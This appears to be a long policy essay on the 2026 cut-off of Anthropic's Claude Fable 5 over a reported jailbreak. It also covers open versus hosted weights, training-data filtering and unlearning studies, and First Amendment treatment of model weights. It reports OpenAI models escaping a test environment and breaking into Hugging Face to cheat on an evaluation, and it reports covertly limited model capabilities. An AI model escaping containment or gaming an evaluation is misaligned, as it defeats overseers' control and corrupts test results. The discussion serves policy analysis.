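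Anthropic had a stake in this result, and one reported technique does not show what a more determined attacker might have achieved. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service could do more harm with a jailbroken model, but outsiders can't check the government's assessment.

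### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for his evidence and for the criteria for restoring access. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

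Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models.

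The table compares what Anthropic did with what a developer can do after publishing weights.

| Power | Anthropic with Fable 5 | A developer after publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse | Sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Refuse | Blocked requests that looked like hacking | Can train the model to refuse, but users can undo the training |
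| Repair | Added a new classifier for all users | Can publish a better version, but the old copies still work |
| Withdraw | Disabled the model worldwide the same day | Can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same |

The cut-off was fast but crude, since Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by excluding Americans too. More than 100 security researchers objected that the cut-off was hampering defensive work. A provider that checked every customer's identity in advance could follow such an order more precisely, but its customers would lose some privacy.

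### What users and rivals did

Some evidence about users comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and by the end of the month that model had 6.7% of the traffic. The post concludes that GLM mostly took the share Anthropic lost.

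The figures don't establish that. GLM-5.2 was new and cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's share was 19.1% before it released Fable 5, so its share fell only 1.5 percentage points below its normal level. The post also gives GLM's earlier share as zero, although its daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and a company that has built its software around one provider would probably have moved more slowly.

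Rivals used the order in their advertising. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana AI offered its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order can have affected only the timing and marketing of these models, because nobody trains a leading model in a few days. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that none of these events was a coincidence.

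OpenAI benefited through no action of its own, because its GPT-5.5 became the strongest model on sale. The government also asked OpenAI to initially limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

The value of being able to withdraw a model depends on how soon people can find a substitute. Suppose there is a probability p that a dangerous flaw in the safeguards comes to light just after release. Misuse would then cause h dollars of damage a month. The provider takes d months to stop it, and an open-weight model that is equally useful for the same misuse appears after s months. If s is greater than d, the power to withdraw saves on average about

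p × h × (s − d)

A model might have a 10% chance of a flaw that causes $10 million of damage a month. If responding takes half a month and a substitute appears after five months, withdrawing access prevents 4.5 months of damage. The expected saving is 0.1 × $10 million × 4.5, or $4.5 million. If people can already download a substitute, withdrawal saves nothing.

In defending Fable 5, Anthropic in effect claimed that s was zero for the ability Amazon had reported. But s was not zero for programming in general. Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little about the behaviour that prompted it and withheld a programming ability that customers could not get elsewhere. The order looks more reasonable if officials expected someone to find a broader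 jailbreak soon, since Anthropic accepts that someone probably will eventually.

### Why release is irreversible

If Lutnick had sent the same letter to a company that had published its weights three days earlier, the company could only have deleted the file from its own site. Everyone who had already downloaded it would still have had a working model. In this respect, published weights are like the hydrogen bomb principle after *The Progressive* printed it.

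Access to the largest models can be partly withdrawn because they need servers to run, whereas someone who knows a principle needs no equipment to remember it. Many users of large open-weight models rent access from companies that run them, as OpenRouter's customers do. A government could order the companies within its reach to stop, and casual users would lose access for a while. It could not easily stop hosts in other countries or anyone with enough chips to run the models themselves. Such orders will also achieve less as hardware gets cheaper.

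A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but once it has published them it can't go back to being the only host. That is a reason to start with hosting when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. The reason weakens as evidence about the danger accumulates and comparable models become available, and it has to be weighed against what users lose while the weights are unpublished.

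### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules that take almost the opposite approach to the American order. The rules would control 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. A foreign company could therefore use a Chinese model that it might not be allowed to install.

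China would ban some AI exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An analyst quoted in the article says "important" large models fall into a second category, whose export the state restricts but does not ban.

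American officials restricted the use of Fable 5 because they feared what foreigners might do with it, whereas the Chinese draft mainly protects technology. Foreigners don't obtain that technology by sending requests to a model, except for what they can learn through distillation. The Chinese ministry also wants to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. The exemption for APIs fits that aim less well, because it leaves the provider to stop foreign customers from asking a hosted model for malicious software.

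The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, including model weights. The ministry promised simplified licences for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a developer might need permission before first publishing a model that contains restricted technology. The state could control the release only at that stage, because the weights would be exempt once they were public. The final wording will determine whether uploading a model for anyone in the world to download counts as an export.

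The consultation closed on 15 November, but companies had to register certain overseas transfers from the day the draft appeared. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, which would have gone further than the draft does.

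### The costs of hosting

A customer who relies on a hosted model can lose it without doing anything wrong. Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers when the order arrived. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously (*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 2026). European companies had no ready alternative of the same quality. Even so, 43% of organisations in a survey Birchall cites put cost and performance ahead of national control.

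Building data centres in Europe would not solve this problem by itself. The French AI and Digital Council points out that an American company could switch off its service even if the computers were in France. A customer can reduce the risk by using several providers or by keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Nobody can withdraw that model, though it may be a few months behind.

Hosting also exposes customers' data. Anthropic required customers to accept 30-day data retention to use Fable 5, and admitted that this policy hurt it with customers. A law firm or hospital may have a duty of confidentiality that rules out such terms. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no outside company would see its clients' or patients' records. The same privacy would also hide a criminal's misuse of the model.

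Providers can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic covertly limited some of the model's capabilities at first, then reversed this after researchers and developers accused it of secret sabotage. Someone who holds a weight file can check that it hasn't changed, but a customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider's word or keep testing the answers.

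The most serious drawback of hosting may be the power it gives governments. In 1979 the US government had to persuade a judge before it could block Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. In 2026 one cabinet member sent a letter, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product the same evening. Other departments did not formally review the decision. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

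Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes speculation that officials had singled the company out. No public evidence proves this, but it is hard to rule out because the directive came in a private letter that gave few reasons.

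Cut-offs may also drive customers towards models that no one can withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser make this argument, and note that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The June order can't have caused most of that rise, because the blog post's figures show four Chinese companies already handling about two thirds of the traffic in the first week of June, before Fable 5 existed. Low prices and better models are likelier causes. If further cut-offs persuade customers to run open-weight models themselves, providers will be able to monitor less of what people do with AI, and the next order will affect fewer customers.

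## What is lost when a general-purpose model is restricted?

Restricting a model takes away all its uses, not just the dangerous ones. When the June 2026 directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a hacking technique, customers also lost everything else they used the model for. Keeping bomb designs secret never caused a loss on the same scale, because hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory needed them.

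### From bomb designs to encryption

Nuclear secrecy hindered some civilian work, including private research on fusion power, as Keith Brueckner found when he applied for patents. But a power company could build a reactor without knowing how to make plutonium implode, so the US government could keep weapon designs secret while publishing a great deal about reactors. It began publishing this reactor information in the 1950s under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

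Encryption was harder to restrict because ordinary businesses needed it. It does one kind of job, keeping information secret or proving who sent it, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and software companies all wanted it. The US government tried to compromise by letting companies export weak versions. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has only

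2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version in about eight days, using spare computing time. Foreign customers had little reason to buy such a product, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls step by step. By January 2000 companies could export most retail products with strong encryption after a government review. Court challenges and foreign software also weakened the controls, but the lost sales gave a rich industry a reason to fight them.

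Model weights have many more uses than encryption. The same file can be used to write a company's software, tutor a child in algebra and help someone attack a hospital's network. Commercial pressure against controls is therefore likely to be at least as strong as it was for encryption, but the wider range of possible harm gives officials more reason to resist that pressure. The compromise over encryption is also harder to repeat for weights. Officials could weaken encryption by shortening the key, but no similar setting reduces a model's ability to hack without affecting its ability to program.

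### What open-weight models are worth

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate. It uses OpenRouter's records from May to September 2025, which covered just under 1% of the market for running language models. Customers used closed models for about 80% of their tokens, even though these cost about six times as much as open ones on average. In a simulation where customers stopped using any closed model that an open one beat on both price and test scores, their spending fell by about 70%. Across a world market of $35.1 billion, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Other assumptions gave savings between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

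But customers could have saved this money and didn't, so restricting open-weight models would not take it from them. Nagle and Yue also ran the simulation in reverse, moving users of open models to closed ones. The result, $350 million to $1.23 billion, is much smaller and is a better guide to what customers would have lost in 2025 if open-weight models had disappeared.

Even the smaller figure is uncertain. It leaves out people who run models on their own machines, and the value of fine-tuning and of ideas that spread from open models. Closed developers might also raise their prices with less competition. Customers have moved heavily towards open-weight models since 2025, so the loss would probably be larger now.

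The larger figure leaves out the cost of switching. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that this cost can be significant for a company that has built its systems around one model. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Nagle (2025) discloses in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* that Meta, which has published the weights of many of its own models, commissioned an earlier review of open-source AI's economic effects from the foundation.

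How much a customer saves depends on the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares what it cost to run one large set of tests on several models in the summer of 2026:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 |
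| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 |

Users who needed the best open-weight model paid 29% less than they would have for GPT-5.6 Sol, but waited about twice as long for answers. The saving was nearly 80% for those whose work GLM-5.2 could handle. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that customers tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large amounts of less valuable work. A restriction would probably cost businesses that process a lot of routine text on a small budget the most.

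Part of what customers gain from open-weight models comes out of other companies' profits. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, found that shares in two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17% around the announcement of Kimi K3, while Microsoft's fell 0.5%. Other news also moved the markets on those days, so the falls don't measure Kimi's effect. But they fit Taboga's argument that a free model most threatens companies with little else to sell.

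Meta also commissioned an estimate for the United Kingdom from Public First, a consultancy. *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai* estimates that faster and wider adoption could add £40 billion in economic growth by 2035. Public First polled 541 senior managers in late 2025, interviewed several businesses and built its own economic models. More than three quarters of the managers said they would adopt an open-source tool made for their industry. The estimate is a poor measure of what a restriction would cost, because people often say they would use a product that doesn't exist yet and because the estimate depends on the government removing several obstacles.

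Governments value open weights for benefits that are harder to measure in money. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, an OECD paper argues that open weights let governments keep sensitive data on their own machines and depend less on foreign suppliers. The evidence of benefits to researchers is mostly indirect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models' economic effects and turned to a European Commission estimate that open science, which covers far more than AI, adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy.

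An incident in July 2026 illustrates what defenders could lose. OpenAI models under test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The closed models' developers could have solved the problem by giving Hugging Face special access, so the case shows the value of a model without strict safeguards more than the value of open weights. But Hugging Face needed help that week, and running the model itself also let it keep its confidential data in-house.

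### Why nobody can cut a paragraph out of a model

Restricting a model would sacrifice much less if a government could remove only the dangerous part, as it can with a document. For example, censors cut Frank's main conclusions from the report on the Nth Country Experiment, and the rest is still readable.

A weights file has no passage on viruses for a censor to find. The model uses many of the same weights for a question about vaccines as for a question about weapons, so changing them affects both. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its ability at two tasks is

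vaccines = 2w₁ + w₂

weapons = w₁ + 2w₂

If both weights are 1, the model scores 3 on each task. Changing only w₂, to −0.5, lowers the weapons score to 0 but also lowers the vaccines score to 1.5. Changing both weights, w₁ to 2 and w₂ to −1, lowers the weapons score to 0 and keeps the vaccines score at 3.

That solution is easy to find with two weights and two known tasks. A real model has billions of weights and more abilities than anyone can list, and nobody has formulas like these for them. A developer can still search for a change that lowers one test score and keeps others high, but can't be sure what else the change affects. The user can also reverse the change with further training.

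### Filtering the training data

Developers can instead remove dangerous documents before training, so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a small AI classifier in the last part of training to restore documents that looked harmless. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

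The researchers tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

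The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training.

This is a large improvement on a very weak starting point. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. It uses about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. If the same ratio held for the example model with a $12.5 million training run, undoing the filter would cost about $7,000.

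The right data may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology papers and questions they used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This would stop a casual user but probably not a state.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. The filtered models answered the questions well when the researchers gave them a summary of the relevant paper. A user could do the same by connecting the model to a search engine. But a person who can find the right paper may not need the model to explain it, so the model adds less danger in that case than when it supplies the knowledge itself.

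Filtering individual words may do less damage to useful knowledge than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their method leaves a document in place but stops the model from learning from the medical tokens (words or parts of words) in it. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

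Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their model's answers to common health questions became ten times less likely to be correct. If a developer removed virology to prevent misuse, doctors and vaccine researchers would lose the model's help with it too.

Specialised models are a separate problem. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and help biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but about as good for other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and predictions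 barely got worse for the family that includes influenza.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The table gives the highest costs they found for restoring the models' ability to predict viral sequences. These costs cover only computing, at their price of $4 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Weights in the model | Operations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 × 10¹⁸ | About $1 |
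| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | About $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ | $47 to $79 |

Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the attacker doesn't have to pay much for data either. The cost rises with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has tested that. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for language models, so it is too early to extrapolate from small models to leading ones.

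The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has sometimes made models easier to trick into producing it, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

### Removing knowledge after training

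Removing knowledge from a finished model would be cheaper than training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Before any tampering, this worked about as well as filtering the training data. But it failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles contained none of the missing material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles.

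Filtering and circuit breaking can complement each other. A filtered model with circuit breaking was worse at using dangerous information that the user supplied. But no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant papers.

Developers can also plan for removal during training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a separate group of units to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for instance, changed mainly the weights in the virology group, which the developer could later delete. In a test on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code), deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to normal.

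Each of the four groups can be present or absent, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A developer could publish the weights without the virology group and host the full version for approved laboratories. Deletion also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. When a different method was used to erase the same subjects after training, fine-tuning restored almost all of what the model had lost.

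This is the closest anyone has come to removing a single area of knowledge from a model, but it is a long way from working on a leading one. The largest model in the study had 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do useful or dangerous work. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is a likely example, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Removing that skill would make a model a worse programmer, while a model without virology could still be very good at accounting.

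### The dispute of July and August 2026

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

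By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had become much better at hacking and had come closer to the best closed models. A 2024 study that Özcan and colleagues cite put them 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 report, which Uren cites, put them 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. The strongest open-weight models also now came from China. Officials who in 2024 had mainly asked whether American developers should be free to publish weights were now asking whether American companies should be free to use foreign ones.

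Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials were again pushing to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 they had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered an official security warning and an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had blocked all three measures.

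The officials' new argument was about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren thought an outright ban made little sense, because Chinese models were cheap, capable and easy for American companies to run privately. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against files that anyone can download. It could still work against large companies, because they have lawyers and don't want to lose government contracts, but they are also the users least likely to attack anyone.

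Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that dozens of companies published on 24 July, defends open weights. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find faults in open models that a closed developer might miss. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

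Many signatories had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. It also reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the others. That left Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

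Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about his main fear, that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI and keep it for its army and police. He added that the ban would not prevent hacking or biological attacks either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

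Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Whether wide access favors defenders probably depends on the field. In cybersecurity, open weights helped Hugging Face investigate an attack, but GLM-5.3 also turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits. We can't infer much about biology from either case.

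Critics suspected Anthropic's motives as well. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Compulsory tests could have that effect if they are expensive, or if a developer can pass only by keeping control of its model. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This answers part of the objection but doesn't help a small company that wants to publish a leading model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Amodei says testing would have to be global, so the plan also depends on China's cooperation.

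An article on Just Security proposed a middle course, which was to allow any model onto the American market, including Chinese open-weight ones, if it passed safety assessments. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposed restrictions more firmly. It compared a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese companies took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is fair about the harm to customers, but it leaves out the security risk that someone could improve an open-weight model and send copies to thousands of strangers, which nobody can do with a car.

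In August the White House chose a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models that are already public. It therefore preserved the benefits of published weights but did little about their risks. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the system relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and that China doesn't care about that. Officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

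## Do laws written for information fit weights?

The White House framework of August 2026 is voluntary, so officials did not have to decide how the law classifies weights. A compulsory rule would raise that question, because a developer could challenge the rule in court. American law has at least three categories that might cover weights: speech, nuclear secrets and exports. These categories were developed for documents, programs and goods.

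### Source code as speech

In the 1990s programmers challenged export controls on encryption under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him share its source code or a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district court ruled that the paper and the source code were both speech. It argued that even object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was a kind of language. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. It took no position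 on object code.

That opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing. Other courts adopted similar reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it. The court saw the order as a restriction on what the program did, with only an incidental effect on expression.

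Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks these cases establish only that a text can be speech even if it is code. Campaigners often shorten them to "code is speech", which is a much broader claim.

### A list of numbers

Rozenshtein argues that weights fall outside even this protection. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. To illustrate the difference, he sets the short program for a toy model beside the model's weights. A program for a single unit of a network might contain the line

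output = max(0, w1\*x1 + w2\*x2 + b)

and the unit's weights might be

0.8127, −0.0394, 0.2206

A programmer can see from the first line that the unit multiplies, adds and replaces any negative result with zero, and can argue that another design would work better. The programmer would find nothing to argue about in the three numbers, and a real model has billions of them.

Rozenshtein argues that a weights file isn't speech just because researchers can learn about a model by examining the file. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Almost any object or act, including a bank robbery, conveys information about itself.

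In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield make the related argument that weights are rarely anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. They also doubt that a model's answers are its developer's speech, since developers build models to say countless things that the developers neither know nor believe. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise treat sharing weights as conduct in *Securing the Weights*.

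This difference is relevant by the test set out at the start. The Ninth Circuit protected Snuffle because people could read it and discuss the ideas in it, and that reason does not apply to a file that nobody can read. The First Amendment may still protect weights for other reasons.

### Data, users and editors

One such reason is that weights resemble scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph is also unreadable to most people, yet courts may well protect its publication as part of scientific work. Weights could count as a highly compressed summary of the training data. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. This seems right for a commercial chatbot, but less convincing for a small model that researchers publish so that others can check their results.

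Another argument for First Amendment protection rests on the rights of people who use models. Nobody reads the object code of a video game, but the government still can't ban the game's sale, because players have rights too. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a right to information one of its main grounds for protecting AI. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. In April 2024, he thought this was unlikely to matter much because most people used hosted models and didn't need the weights.

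That answer is weaker now that Chinese open-weight models account for much of the traffic on OpenRouter. Customers there don't download the files, but the companies that run the models for them must have copies. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside company has an even better argument, since it can use a model only by holding a copy.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the most ambitious reply. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to rules on the size, development and distribution of language models. This is the hardest test for a law restricting speech, and it requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He would not apply it to rules on models of protein folding or the game of Go, which he would treat like other scientific data.

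Paradis starts with a language model's training text, which is speech that people select. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company exercises protected editorial judgment when it curates other people's posts, even if algorithms do the sorting. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a developer's choice of training text differently. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

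Paradis also argues that weights don't have to be readable to be protected as speech. People can't read the pits on a compact disc, but the pits encode speech that a machine can recover, and courts protect music without asking what idea it conveys. The comparison is imperfect, as Paradis partly concedes, because a disc player recovers the song that the musicians recorded, while a model usually produces sentences that nobody wrote. He replies that existing case law doesn't make protection depend on this difference.

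The argument about editorial judgment is strongest against a law aimed at a model's opinions. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The argument is weaker against a law that restricts a model because it can write exploits, since such a law applies regardless of the developer's editorial preferences. Salib and his co-authors expect courts to judge safety laws by intermediate scrutiny, a milder test. Under this test, the government would have to show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

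They compare a safety rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. By the same reasoning, a safety test could lawfully keep a model off the market even if no developer yet knew how to pass it. A regulator that rejected every application unread, or deliberately set impossible standards, would fail even the milder constitutional test.

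### Which part of a model deserves more protection?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the same cases as Paradis and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They compare a model with the plans of a skyscraper, where the architect's design may be expressive but the lift shafts and foundations are functional. Engineers write, discuss and teach the algorithms for training and running models, so those algorithms probably count as speech. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, so weights are closer to object code.

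| | Algorithms | Weights of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected, because people use them to communicate | Probably not protected |
| Paradis | Weaker protection, because they are mostly instructions | Strong protection, because they encode selected speech |

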